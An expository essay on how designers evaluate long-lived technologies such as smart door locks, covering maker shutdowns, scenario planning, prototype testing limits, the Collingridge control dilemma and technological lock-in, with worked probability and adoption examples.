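# Judging technology designs before their consequences are known: evaluation over time and scenario methods

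## Design decisions that outlast the conditions in which they were made

Designers usually judge a product by testing it before they sell it. They build a prototype, watch people use it and fix what goes wrong. This works well when the effects that matter show up quickly, but many products and systems stay in use for ten, twenty or fifty years. In that time owners move, companies fail or merge, laws change, and people find uses that nobody tested. Designers and researchers can respond in two broad ways: they can evaluate the design repeatedly while people use it, or they can discuss the futures in which it might have to work before anyone builds it.

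A hypothetical lock for the front door of a house or flat opens by phone. The phone sends a request to a server that the maker runs. The server checks whose phone it is, sends the lock the command to open, and logs the door, the person and the time. The lock should last fifteen years.

Before launch, a smart lock's designers can measure how long the bolt takes to move after a tap on the screen, how often the lock fails to open or opens for the wrong phone, what each unit costs to make, and what buyers would pay. A few weeks of testing with thirty households would cover most of this. They can even run the motor through fifteen years' worth of openings in a month to see how it wears. But they can't speed up changes in the company or the neighbourhood, so no bench test covers the maker's bankruptcy in year six, a landlord who reads the log in year eight to see which tenants have overnight guests,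 or a detective who asks in year eleven for every entry since the tenant moved in.

Real locks have already had this kind of trouble. The founders of the Dutch smart-lock maker LOQED (2024) told their more than ten thousand customers that they had filed for bankruptcy. They had worked on the lock for over eight years, and the market for expensive smart locks was smaller than they had estimated. The customers fared fairly well. A foundation took over the platform and kept the locks online, and owners could set an access code that opened the door without a connection. By July 2024, Shelly Group had bought the technology and promised to keep the servers running.

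Owners of the Kevo lock lost more, because support for its app and web portal ended on November 14, 2025, after more than a decade of service, according to Kwikset's *What does the November 14th, 2025 Kevo app shutdown mean*. ASSA ABLOY, the successor to the company that originally marketed the lock, made the decision. Physical keys and fobs still worked, and owners got a discount on a replacement, with options that included a lock from Level, a sister brand. Seven months later ASSA ABLOY laid off most of Level's staff, the technology news site AppleInsider reported, though the company disputed reports that Level was closing and said it would keep supporting the locks. Basic unlocking through Apple's home system should continue whatever happens because it runs locally, but Level's app and automatic unlocking depend on the company's cloud.

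How much the owner of a smart lock loses when its maker withdraws support depends heavily on whether the lock was designed, years earlier, to open without the server. Buyers have little chance of taking this risk into account. *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024) reports a check of 184 connected products, including door locks, by staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. On 163 of the product pages (88.6 per cent), they found no statement of how long the maker would support the device. Two pages promised "lifetime" support while the maker's own support pages gave an end date, and in one of those cases security updates had stopped in 2021. The staff allowed three minutes per page and did not open linked documents, so the figure measures how hard the information is to find. Some of the makers had published it elsewhere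 on their sites. Still, a buyer who wants a lock to last fifteen years mostly can't tell whether the maker plans to support it for that long.

The log raises a different problem, because it reveals more the longer it is kept. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, points out that police can use such records to look back to a time before they suspected anyone. In September 2018 a Dallas police officer, Amber Guyger, shot Botham Jean dead in his own apartment and said she had mistaken it for hers. The district attorney's office then obtained a warrant for the data from both apartments' electronic locks, the news site The Root reported. Many people would welcome that use, since records of when the doors locked and unlocked could support or undermine the officer's account. But a maker that keeps the log for cases like this one will also have it when any other request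 arrives.

### What counts as an unwanted outcome

A *design decision* is a choice that fixes a feature of a product or system, such as what data it stores or whether it works without a server. The lock's design involves hundreds of them, and most, like the colour of the casing, hardly matter after launch.

A *long-lived system* is one that stays in use long enough for its users, surroundings or purposes to change substantially. This takes no fixed number of years; a phone app might qualify after three, and a garden bench perhaps never. The Square Kilometre Array, a pair of radio telescopes in South Africa and Australia, is an extreme case. Planning began in the 1990s, the operations teams should take over in mid-2027, and the observatory should then run for at least fifty years. In *Architecting Complex, Long-Lived Scientific Software* (2023), Ernst, Klein and colleagues describe how they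 designed part of its software. They assume that the telescopes will operate in a context their first designers could not fully understand, with faster processors and better networks, and that any room they leave for later change still has to fit today's budget and schedule.

An *unwanted outcome* is a harmful effect of a design on its users or others, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Everyday talk of "unintended consequences" tends to leave out the harms that people foresaw. *Speculation for RE*, by Darby, Sawyer and Bencomo, traces this confusion through several decades of social science (RE is requirements engineering, the work of establishing what a piece of software has to do). In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about the unanticipated results of planned actions. Later writers, and Merton himself, came to use "unintended" and "unanticipated" interchangeably. Frank de Zwart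 objected in 2015 that this had hidden the effects that people anticipate and do not want, but bring about anyway. The only combination he rules out is an effect that somebody intends without anticipating it. Everett Rogers, who studied how innovations spread, adds that whether a consequence is desirable depends on who is judging.

For harmful effects, these distinctions leave four cases worth keeping apart, once the unanticipated ones are split by whether the designers could have known.

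Designers foresee some harms and accept them. The lock's designers know that the server will be down for an hour or two in most years, and that somebody will be locked out of their home during that time. They go ahead because the same server lets an owner admit a plumber while away from home. Engineers make such trade-offs every day, which isn't careless if they have weighed the harm, but sometimes they haven't. Darby and colleagues cite work by Walsh and others on designers who wilfully ignore an effect they had anticipated, for instance because decision makers treated the warning as a dissenting opinion.

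Other harms were foreseeable, but the designers missed them. Suppose the lock's account belongs to one member of a couple, who uses the log to check when the other leaves and comes home. The designers had pictured a household as a single customer and never considered this use. News reports had already described abusers using smart-home devices to control family members, according to EFF, and the designers would probably have learned of the problem from one conversation with a women's refuge. Darby and colleagues examine real cases, including Apple's AirTag, which is made for finding lost keys but which stalkers have used to follow people. Later researchers found that short-sightedness was the most common of the obstacles to foresight that Merton identified. Limited time is also a large part of the explanation, since no team can interview everyone.

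Some harms could not have been foreseen when a design was made. Suppose that in the lock's ninth year someone finds a way to infer early dementia from small shifts in when a person goes out and returns, and an insurer asks to buy the logs. No designer could have predicted this at launch, but whether a harm counts as unforeseeable depends on how specifically it is described. A designer could have predicted with fair confidence that somebody would find a new use for the logs, which would have been reason enough to consider storing less. Fewer harms remain unforeseeable as time passes. Kevo's designers had few abandoned smart locks to learn from, but anyone designing a lock in 2026 has several, and would find it hard to argue that the end of server support came as a surprise.

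The remaining case is an effect that the designer intends and other people do not want. Suppose the lock's maker sells landlords a version with a screen that shows every entry in the building. It works as designed, and the tenants hate it. More foresight would not have helped them, because the designers foresaw the effect and the dispute is about whose wishes count. A real dispute resembles this one. According to the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Sues San Francisco Landlords over AI-Powered Surveillance in Tenants' Homes*, three current and former tenants and a tenants' union sued the landlord Equity Residential and the vendor SmartRent in December 2025 over a "smart home" system that includes digital locks. One of the tenants had lived in his apartment for almost six years when the landlord installed it. The plaintiffs allege that the system monitors their comings and goings. That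 is one side's account, and the ACLU expects landlords to describe the devices as a convenience. In an earlier New York case, which EFF describes, tenants who objected to compulsory smart locks won a settlement in 2019 that gave them the option of a physical key.

### Two responses

*Evaluation over time* means studying a design repeatedly while it is in use, to find out how it affects people and whether those effects have changed since the last study. The lock's maker, for example, might check every year how many openings fail, how many of the locks are now on rented flats, and who has asked for the logs. Because it examines real events, it can detect outcomes that nobody had imagined, such as the insurer's request. Its weakness is that the design may have become hard to change by the time the evidence is clear (the "control dilemma").

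*Discussion of possible futures* takes place before the designers commit themselves. They ask what the design might do in conditions that do not exist yet, and whether they would still choose it. The usual tool is the *scenario*, a description of a possible future situation and, often, of how it came about. A scenario for the lock could be that it is 2034, the maker went bankrupt in the spring, and a family gets home at midnight with two sleeping children. Even designers who don't expect this to happen can see that the family has no other way in. Some scenarios are presented as likely and others only as possible. Either way, a change at this stage takes a few hours at a drawing board, but the designers may imagine the wrong events.

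Scenario discussions and repeated evaluation can inform each other. A team that has discussed the midnight bankruptcy scenario knows to monitor the maker's finances, and if a yearly check finds landlords among the customers, the next discussion can start from that finding.

### Where scenarios came from

Scenario planning began with a military version of the lock designers' problem. In the 1950s the US armed forces had to choose which weapons to develop without knowing what the political world would look like when the work was finished many years later. At the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, the strategist Herman Kahn wrote scenarios of an accidental nuclear war, partly to show that existing plans rested on wishful thinking. Kahn introduced the approach to a wider public in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) and, with Anthony Wiener, applied it to society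 at large in *The Year 2000* (1967).

Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, follows the scenario technique from post-war thermonuclear defence projects into corporate planning from the late 1960s, and calls it "non-calculative", a way to imagine alternative futures without computing them. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell became the famous example. A study it began in 1967 concluded that the industry could not keep expanding at its usual rate even until 1985. Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell's French company, tried Kahn's method, but managers learned little new from the first attempt. In 1972 the planners presented senior management with a later set of scenarios, which described a coming scarcity of oil and a sharp rise in its price. The price shock came in 1973. Admirers have credited scenarios with much of Shell's later growth, but one well-timed success is weak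 evidence for a method. Practitioners also wrote a good part of that literature, and companies whose scenarios were wrong had less reason to write about them.

In the 1990s software designers borrowed the word "scenario" and used it on a smaller scale. Their scenarios described one person trying to get something done with a system that did not exist yet, such as a resident who comes home with shopping in both hands and a flat phone battery. John Carroll, a leading advocate of this *scenario-based design*, valued such stories in 1995 for being "meaningful to and discussable by users", which a technical specification seldom is. Software architects developed a stricter form, in which a scenario names an event, the conditions in which it happens and a response that engineers can measure. For the lock, one might be that the server goes offline at night and the door still opens within two seconds.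 The Square Kilometre Array team used this method. Ernst and colleagues report that a 2018 review of one part of its software started from more than fifty scenarios, analysed the eleven most important and identified 57 risks.

Computing researchers have since returned to larger questions about technology and society. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 59 papers that used scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. About two appeared each year from 2015 to 2020, then 11 in 2022, 14 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. Artificial intelligence was the main subject of 21 papers, 20 of them from 2022 or later. Some researchers wanted to anticipate threats. Others wanted to learn, before launch, what people need from a technology or how they would react to it. Still others wanted to provoke ethical reflection or help marginalised groups imagine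 their own futures. The review probably misses a good deal of relevant work because it covers only one publisher's digital library and a fixed list of search terms. The field has no agreed vocabulary, so similar work may be called scenario building, speculative design or science-fiction prototyping.

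## Why a test at the time of decision may say little about the future

Nobody expects a few weeks of testing in thirty households to reveal that a door lock's maker will go bankrupt in year six. Salovaara, Oulasvirta and Jacucci (2017) argue in *Evaluation of Prototypes and the Problem of Possible Futures* that every prototype test has the same difficulty, even a careful one that seems to go well. They write about human–computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design for them, but their argument also applies to door locks.

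1. Evaluators test a prototype in the present, in conditions that they have partly chosen themselves.
2. People will use the finished product in the future, in conditions that the evaluators know only in part.
3. The evaluators can observe only the test, so their conclusions about later use are only as good as the test's resemblance to the conditions of that use.

The *present–future gap* is the difference between the conditions in which designers test a prototype and those in which people will use the finished product. Because of this gap, evaluators can run a test correctly and still reach a false conclusion if the future conditions they tested for never occur.

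A test done now doesn't have to resemble future use in every respect, only in the conditions that would change the result. The speeded-up motor test works, for example, because a motor wears out in much the same way in 2036 as in 2026. But designers often don't know which conditions would change the result.

Salovaara and colleagues think HCI researchers overlooked the gap because they took their methods from other fields. From psychology they learned to run controlled experiments and to guard against known sources of error, such as the order effect, in which people do better on later tasks through practice or worse through fatigue. But psychologists don't usually study products that don't exist yet, so they had no reason to develop a safeguard against testing a future product under present conditions.

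### Bringing a possible future into a test

Salovaara and colleagues divide evaluation into three stages. In *envisioning*, designers imagine the product and its use, such as a parent at the office opening the front door for a plumber. In *concretisation*, they turn this vision into something they can observe today by deciding whom to recruit, where to fit the locks, how long to leave them there and what to measure. In *projection*, they work out what the results suggest about the future they imagined, so that "the lock opened on 998 of 1,000 attempts" becomes "families can rely on this lock". Evaluators who project ask what a finding would mean if the imagined future came about, which differs from predicting what will happen. HCI researchers have developed many methods for envisioning but have paid much less attention to the other two stages.

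Evaluators who concretise a future can bring the test closer to it through *control* or *staging*. Control means suppressing features of the present that they don't expect to last. For example, the lock's designers could take away the participants' metal keys. Staging means adding features of the future that don't exist yet, for example by shutting down the server for a night to imitate a bankruptcy. With too little of either, the test remains a study of the present. Too much control stops people from behaving naturally, and heavy staging can cost so much that the evaluators can afford only a handful of participants or a very short trial.

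The paper describes eight techniques, each of which can go wrong. The simplest is *narrowing*, in which evaluators study fewer aspects of the future. The lock's designers might test how the door opens and ignore the log. This makes the test cheaper but may leave out the part that will matter most. Evaluators can also *remove* something from the setting, as when they clear a room of pens and paper to study fully digital note-taking, or *inhibit* its use, as when they ask participants to stay off their usual messaging apps. In both cases people may do things only because the evaluators have left them no alternative. Salovaara and colleagues therefore consider these techniques safest for features that will be absent from the imagined future or have no bearing on the question. *Gamification* turns the study into a game. In one trial of an augmented-reality map, teams competed, which kept them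 interested through repetitive tasks. But people may do things to win a game that they would never do when using the map normally.

*Propping*, one of the staging techniques, uses physical props, invented content, actors, and "Wizard of Oz" simulations, in which a hidden person plays the part of software that doesn't exist yet. It is expensive, and a team can easily spend the money depicting the wrong future in detail. Evaluators can also *select a setting* where people need the product unusually often. Researchers studying group messaging took their prototype to a mass sports event, where groups were bound to get separated. They saw plenty of messages, but the findings might not hold in a normal week. Finally, evaluators can *recruit* participants who already resemble future users. To compare flat and three-dimensional phone maps fairly, one team recruited competitive players of the shooting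 game Counter-Strike, because most people had far more practice with flat maps. The players may also have been more competitive than the average pedestrian, and the team could not tell whether that affected the results.

Evaluators learn from textbooks to consider external validity, which is whether a finding also holds for people and places outside the study. Salovaara and colleagues add *projective validity*, which is the extent to which a study's conclusions hold in the future contexts that matter. Often nobody can establish this until later, if ever, so evaluators may not know whether they have concretised the right future. A study of disaster-relief equipment, for example, may concern a disaster that never happens.

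In the meantime, Salovaara and colleagues want evaluators to state a *margin of tolerance*, the range of futures in which they expect the findings to hold. Evaluators write down how far ahead they are looking, which features they staged or controlled and in what detail, and which features of the present they assume will last. For the lock trial, the margin might be "fifteen years, provided that the maker keeps the server running and the people behind the door are the ones who control the account". Readers would then see how much the lock's reliability depends on the maker. The margin is still a subjective judgement, as Salovaara and colleagues admit, and evaluators can't list an assumption they don't know they are making. When experts can't agree on which futures are possible, there may be no margin to state. A study can then show only that the prototype would be useful in at least one future.

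### What Classroom 2000 found and missed

The paper's main illustration is Classroom 2000, a project at the Georgia Institute of Technology that tried to build the lecture room of the near future. *Teaching and Learning as Multimedia Authoring* (Abowd, Atkeson and colleagues, 1996) describes its early trials. In a ten-week graduate course on human-computer interaction, the teacher wrote on an electronic whiteboard while the system recorded the sound. Some of the 25 students took notes with a pen on small computers, six to twelve of which worked at any time. Software then combined the slides, handwriting and recording into web pages that students could review after class.

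At the end of the course, 24 students rated the system from 1 to 5. They were most positive about how much it helped them learn the subject (3.94), but the subject was interface design, and they had been redesigning the system as coursework. They were lukewarm about the pen computers, which scored 2.88 for making the class more effective. The screens were too small, and some machines crashed during lectures. Abowd and colleagues called the exercise more of a feasibility study than a proper test of usefulness.

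In a much larger evaluation, *Enriching Everyday Activities through the Automated Capture and Access of Live Experiences*, Brotherton (2001) studied the same system, by then called eClass, with data from 2,335 recorded lectures. In surveys, 59 per cent of students said they could pay better attention because the notes would be available afterwards, and 14 per cent disagreed. Brotherton found no reliable evidence that students started skipping lectures, which people had often asked the team about. Brotherton also compared two sections of a software engineering course with the same teacher, where only one section could see the recorded material. In that section, 42 per cent of students said they took no notes because of the system, compared with none in the other. Brotherton called this "alarming", though exam results did not differ significantly between the sections.

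By the 2010s students were bringing phones, tablets and laptops to lectures, and teachers had to deal with the distraction these devices caused, which Classroom 2000 had not revealed. Salovaara and colleagues attribute this omission to the prototypes' single purpose. A bored student could do little with the pen computer except take notes, and nobody in a 1990s lecture had a phone with messages to read. The Classroom 2000 researchers did try to prevent another kind of distraction, the noise of typing, by leaving out keyboards.

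Salovaara and colleagues also blame the project for failing to discover that students stop taking notes when the material is online. That seems unfair, because Brotherton's results show this effect. The project found this harm but missed the distraction caused by networked, general-purpose devices. The researchers had put the lectures online, so students could stop taking notes right away, but they could be distracted by such a device only if they had one in front of them. Even a test that lasts a single term can therefore reveal a harm that people will still care about twenty years later, provided that the cause of the harm is already present during the test.

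### When a pass tells designers almost nothing

A test result is uninformative about whether a design will turn out well or badly when the result is almost equally likely in either case. Brotherton's survey question about attention is an example. Students in a room without smartphones would have given much the same favourable answers whether or not smartphones were later going to distract their successors, so nobody could have used those answers to predict which would happen.

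Passing the launch test can be weak evidence that a design will turn out well, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 30 per cent of locks like the one in our example are bad designs, meaning that they cause a serious unwanted outcome within fifteen years. Suppose also that 95 per cent of the good designs and 90 per cent of the bad ones pass the test. The pass rates are close because the test covers bolts, batteries and phones, and a lock can do well on all of these even if its maker will go bankrupt six years later. For 1,000 designs, the results would be as follows:

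| | Turns out well | Turns out badly | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passes the launch test | 665 | 270 | 935 |
| Fails the launch test | 35 | 30 | 65 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Of the 935 designs that pass, 270 will turn out badly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.27 ÷ 0.935 ≈ 0.289

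After a pass, the designers should lower their estimate of the chance of a bad outcome only slightly, from 30 per cent to about 29 per cent. A pass multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by the ratio of the pass rate for designs that turn out badly (0.90) to the pass rate for designs that turn out well (0.95), and that ratio is close to one.

Teams would learn more from a failed test. Bad designs fail twice as often as good ones in this example, so a failure raises the chance of a bad outcome to 46 per cent (30 out of 65). But only 65 designs in 1,000 fail, so most teams don't get this warning.

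A bigger trial of the same kind wouldn't help much. With three thousand households instead of thirty, the designers could measure the opening time more exactly, but a lock whose maker is going to fail would open just as fast as any other. They would do better to change the test, for example by disconnecting the lock from the server for a week. If 95 per cent of the good designs passed this test but only 30 per cent of the bad ones did, a pass would lower the chance of a bad outcome from 30 per cent to 12 per cent, even if the trial were no larger than before.

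Real designers don't know these rates and can't measure them until many locks have aged. But before paying for a test, they can at least ask whether they would expect its results to look different if the lock were going to turn out badly.

### Quick faults and frequent releases

Launch tests are still useful despite the present–future gap, because many serious faults, such as a lock that jams, show up at once. But designers normally fix whatever the launch test reveals, so the faults that remain in the finished lock are mostly ones the test could not reveal. A lock that passes probably won't jam, but passing is weak evidence about its effects over the next fifteen years.

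Early faults can also mislead designers into rejecting a good idea. Robinson, Osborne and colleagues (2024) complain in *That's Not Good Science!* that HCI researchers often put unfinished prototypes through tests meant for finished products. In Classroom 2000, for example, students disliked the pen computers partly because of small screens and unreliable machines, which were faults of 1990s hardware. A team that had treated the students' ratings as a judgment of the whole idea would have given up on tablets in lectures, which students later adopted.

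Software companies respond differently, by releasing a small change, watching what happens and then releasing the next one, so they don't need any single test to predict more than the next few weeks. Many use A/B testing, in which they give two versions to different groups of users and keep the one that does better. Salovaara and colleagues accept that the gap is small in such cases, since the company knows the conditions of use almost exactly.

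This is a good answer for the lock's app but a poor one for the door itself, because an update can't add a keyhole, and a bankrupt maker may not be able to send updates at all. Small steps can also add up to a large change that nobody ever tested as a whole. Suppose each release of the lock's software logs one more detail: how long the door stayed open, then whether one person came in or two, then which phones were nearby. Each version does as well as the last in a two-week comparison, but after twenty releases the landlord has a surveillance system. Researchers need field studies that last months or years to notice such slow effects.

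Even a small step can be hard to test by itself if the product depends on other systems. For example, evaluators may be unable to study a new way of paying in a web shop without connecting it to a full catalogue and a delivery service. Salovaara and colleagues concede that their advice works best for products that stand alone. A lock that needs a phone, a server and a manufacturer that stays in business does not stand alone, so its designers would have to imitate far more of the future than the lock itself.

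### Science fiction science

Designers who can't wait for future conditions can try to simulate them. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose doing this with the ordinary tools of behavioural science. Researchers describe or build a version of a technology that does not exist yet, assign present-day participants to different variants, and measure what they think and do. Rahwan and colleagues want to add controlled experiments and quantitative data to the expert discussion and written scenarios that futurists have mostly relied on.

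Their best-known example concerns self-driving cars. From 2016 onwards they published studies of whom a car should put in danger when it cannot avoid a crash. In some of these studies, participants read about hypothetical regulations and said whether they would support a government that adopted them and whether they would buy a car that followed them. As citizens, people wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but as customers they wanted a car that put its passengers first. A regulator who had asked only the first question might have passed a popular law and then found that few people bought the cars. A later online study, the Moral Machine, showed people pictures of such dilemmas and collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world.

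A written description leaves gaps, which participants may fill with science fiction they know. Researchers have therefore tried more realistic simulations. Some have put people inside the self-driving car's dilemma in virtual reality. Others had participants take orders from a robot "boss" that blinked and moved its neck automatically while experimenters, watching through cameras, controlled its decisions and replies. In more expensive simulations, crews have lived in habitats built to imitate a base on Mars.

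The lock's designers could run a fairly cheap experiment of this kind. They could fit locks in volunteers' homes, some with a keyhole and some without, and warn everyone to expect a simulated failure sometime in the next two months. One evening they would shut down the server, with staff standing by to let people in. Unlike an ordinary launch test, this would show how many families had a spare way in, whom they called and how long they waited.

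Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that simulating a future technology can go wrong in four ways. Participants may not behave as real users will, since people are bad at predicting their own feelings even in situations they know well. Researchers may simulate the wrong technology. About twenty years ago, some researchers asked the public about nanotechnology that would enhance human thinking, but the field then developed in other directions. Society may change in the meantime, as when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots. The technology itself may also change what people value. More realistic simulation helps participants behave like real users, but it does not correct a wrong guess about the technology or the society around it.

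For this reason they advise researchers to choose modest topics. The technology should be close, with at least a small-scale prototype. Its effects should appear quickly enough to measure in an experiment, and they should not transform everything at once. For instance, researchers could study whether people would accept parents choosing an embryo's traits, but it would be much harder to study how those choices would change the stigma attached to the unwanted traits over many years. This advice makes the experiments more trustworthy, but it also steers researchers towards questions where the present–future gap is already fairly small. The method is well suited to studying a server failure but not the effect on tenants of living for eight years with a landlord who reads the log, even though the lock is a simple product that already exists.

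It is also too early to say how well the method works. Rahwan and colleagues report that the self-driving studies informed policy recommendations and later legislation, which is evidence of influence. To show projective validity, researchers would have to find that people who live with real self-driving cars want what the participants said they would want. Collecting forty million decisions makes the average more exact, but it doesn't make the imagined car any more like the real one. Rahwan and colleagues worry that officials will put too much trust in precise-looking numbers about an uncertain future.

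Finally, researchers can simulate only a future that somebody has thought of. The lock's designers could stage a bankruptcy, but they could not stage the insurer's request for the logs because nobody had thought of it.

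## Why evidence about a technology tends to arrive late

If the lock's designers can neither foresee nor stage the insurer's request, they could wait for it to arrive and then change the lock, but by then a hundred thousand locks may be sending their records to the server. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, when people could still control it, they can't know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

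This is the *control dilemma*: a technology is easiest to change when its effects are least known, and hardest to change once they are known. It rests on two premises:

- Knowledge: while a technology is easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it.
- Power: once people know about the harms, changing the technology has become costly and slow.

The dilemma arises only when a product's harms are hard to foresee and the product is hard to change once they appear. Designers could prevent the harms they foresaw, and they could fix the others later if the product were easy to change. The lock's maker may not know which icon in the app will confuse people, but it can replace the icon overnight. It can't add a keyhole to a lock it has already sold, but any designer can foresee that people will lose their phones. The log meets both conditions, because nobody foresaw that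 it could reveal dementia, and by the ninth year landlords have built their routines around it and the maker may depend on the income.

### The car and the power station

The legal scholar Edward Parson writes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016) that Collingridge drew on the experience of nuclear power and pollution in the 1960s and 1970s and on the longer history of the car. The car illustrates the knowledge premise well. In a House of Lords debate on motor traffic in July 1908, a speaker described what cars did to cottagers on dusty days, especially on Sunday afternoons, "their only holiday" (Hansard, 1908). A Royal Commission had suggested dealing with the dust by altering the cars, treating the roads or regulating speed, a sensible response to the harm people could see. But Arie Haagen-Smit, working in Los Angeles, did not discover how car exhaust produces smog until the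 1950s. By then millions of cars were on the road, and Parson observes that the cleanup began only afterwards.

Collingridge's study of electricity supply gives another reason why evidence comes late. Planners have to decide many years ahead how many power stations a country will need. They fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they assume generous growth in demand and build more of the large central stations they already have. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, which makes the forecast seem right. Collingridge called this the "hedging circle".

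A planner caught in this circle may never discover that the forecast was too high, because demand grows to use up the surplus. The planners also measured the cost of a mistake as the cost of failing to supply the forecast demand, so building more large stations looked safer than efficiency measures or smaller local generators. Genus and Stirling call this conclusion a fallacy. Something similar could happen with the lock. A maker who expects landlords to want entry records builds a convenient screen for viewing them, landlords get used to it, and the next customer survey shows strong demand for entry records.

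### How a design becomes hard to change

A design is *locked in* when it has become very difficult or expensive to change because other things have come to depend on it. Collingridge called this "entrenchment". Lock-in has several causes, which often reinforce one another.

Sunk cost, money already spent that can't be recovered, can make a technology hard to replace. The owner of a working lock can keep it for nothing or pay for another, and a company that has built a data centre would rather use it than write it off, although in theory past spending shouldn't affect decisions about the future. Collingridge thought the danger was greatest for technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power, the US space shuttle and large irrigation schemes. Large units can be cheaper to run if the decision was right,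 but they make a wrong decision slow and expensive to correct.

The need for compatibility with other products can also make a design hard to change. The economist Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) gives the example of Britain's railways, whose narrow gauge was a reasonable engineering choice at first. By 1915 the American economist Thorstein Veblen was mocking their "silly little bobtail carriages", but a railway company can't widen its wagons without widening the track.

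People also form habits around a technology. In 1873 Christopher Sholes designed the QWERTY layout to stop a typewriter's typing bars from jamming. Employers bought the machines, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it, so the layout outlived the mechanism that had required it. Arthur mentions a report that the Dvorak keyboard of 1932 was 35 per cent faster. Other economists have since disputed such figures, so it is clearer that QWERTY persisted than that it was the inferior layout.

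Institutions can also make a design hard to change, as Foxon (2002) argues in *Technological and institutional 'lock-in' as a barrier to sustainable innovation*. If home insurers started to require a lock that records entries, a maker who wanted to stop keeping records would have to persuade the insurers first.

Some products become more useful as more people choose them, because manufacturers learn from experience, repairers get to know the product, and other companies make things that work with it. Economists call this *increasing returns to adoption*.

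### A worse lock that wins

Arthur built a simple model of increasing returns. People choose one at a time between competing options. Each person takes whichever has the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it:

payoff = the option's own merit + r × the number of people who have already chosen it

With increasing returns, r is greater than zero. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lock that works only through the server has a merit of 5, a rival that also opens without the server has a merit of 8, and r is 0.05 for both. The server-only lock goes on sale a year earlier, so its first hundred buyers have no alternative.

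| Earlier buyers of the server-only lock | Payoff of the server-only lock | Payoff of the rival, with no buyers yet | Next buyer's choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 | Rival |
| 60 | 8 | 8 | Either |
| 100 | 10 | 8 | Server-only lock |
| 200 | 15 | 8 | Server-only lock |

When the rival appears, the next buyer compares a payoff of 10 from the existing lock with 8 from the rival and picks the existing one, though it is the worse lock. Each such purchase raises the existing lock's payoff for the next buyer, so nobody buys the rival. If the first hundred people had been able to buy the rival instead, the next buyer would have received 8 + 0.05 × 100 = 13. Although everyone has chosen sensibly, every later buyer is 3 points worse off than they might have been.

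Correcting the outcome also gets more expensive. A discount worth slightly more than 2 points would win over buyer 101, but buyer 201 would need more than 7. Arthur therefore concludes that small taxes and subsidies stop working once one option is far enough ahead.

An option can also win without a head start. Arthur's full model has two kinds of buyers with different tastes, who arrive in random order. Suppose half are landlords, who rate the server-only lock 3 points above the rival, and half are residents, who rate it 3 points below. At first everyone buys their favourite. But if a chance run of landlords puts the server-only lock more than 60 buyers ahead (3 ÷ 0.05), residents start buying it too, and from then on nobody buys the rival. Arthur shows that in this model one option must eventually take the whole market, but nobody can know in advance which. If both locks launch together,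 each has an even chance. A lead of 30 buyers, gained by luck, raises the leader's chance to about three in four.

Arthur suggests that petrol may have beaten steam in this way. Between 1896 and 1898, one or two petrol cars were temporarily better than the steam cars. Large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol, and steam never caught up. A 1970 NASA study concluded that engineers could design a steam system that weighed about the same as engines already in use, with fuel costs no higher. The study compared a possible design with existing engines, so it doesn't establish that steam cars would have been better. Arthur advises caution about such engineering claims.

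The model leaves out ownership, pricing and buyers' option to wait and see which technology wins. If the benefits of adoption level off, both technologies may survive. *Standardization in Decentralized Economies*, by Auriol and Benaim, uses a different model, in which inferior standards can win when people dislike incompatibility, but lock-in disappears when they don't mind it. A homeowner has little reason to care which door lock the neighbours use, so this kind of lock-in may be weak among houses. It is likely to be much stronger in a block of flats where one system has to open every door.

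### Harms that people knew about early

Leaded petrol is a strong counterexample to the knowledge premise. Researchers discovered in 1921 that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stops engines from "knocking", a fault in the way the fuel burns, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923–24. Kovarik argues in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (1994) that its developers chose it over other viable options. Engineers already knew that replacing a good part of the petrol with ethanol was one remedy, according to Mike Sutton's history of leaded petrol for *Chemistry World*.

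Some scientists objected to leaded petrol straight away. Yandell Henderson, a professor of physiology at Yale, told a conference that lead was as serious a public health menace as infectious diseases, according to the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. He also expected conditions to worsen so gradually that people would be slow to notice the poisoning. The United States adopted leaded petrol in 1925 anyway. According to *ETHYL*, a history of the dispute, Henderson and the physician Alice Hamilton had urged safer alternatives, but the official committee did not investigate those alternatives.

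Collingridge used the later history of lead to explain how experts can delay knowledge. In the 1930s Robert Kehoe was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings came to determine the wrong limit for safe exposure. Collingridge used the term "Kehoe problem" for cases where a few experts dominate a field in this way. More time doesn't necessarily bring better evidence if the same few people produce and judge it.

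How much officials need to know before banning a technology depends on whether they require proof of harm or proof of safety. A defender of the dilemma could argue that officials did not know enough to ban leaded petrol in 1925, because Henderson had a warning but no count of injured motorists. Early evidence will nearly always be too thin for officials who require proof of harm. If they had required proof of safety instead, they would have had good reason to stop leaded petrol that year. The knowledge premise therefore depends partly on the burden of proof, which a government can change.

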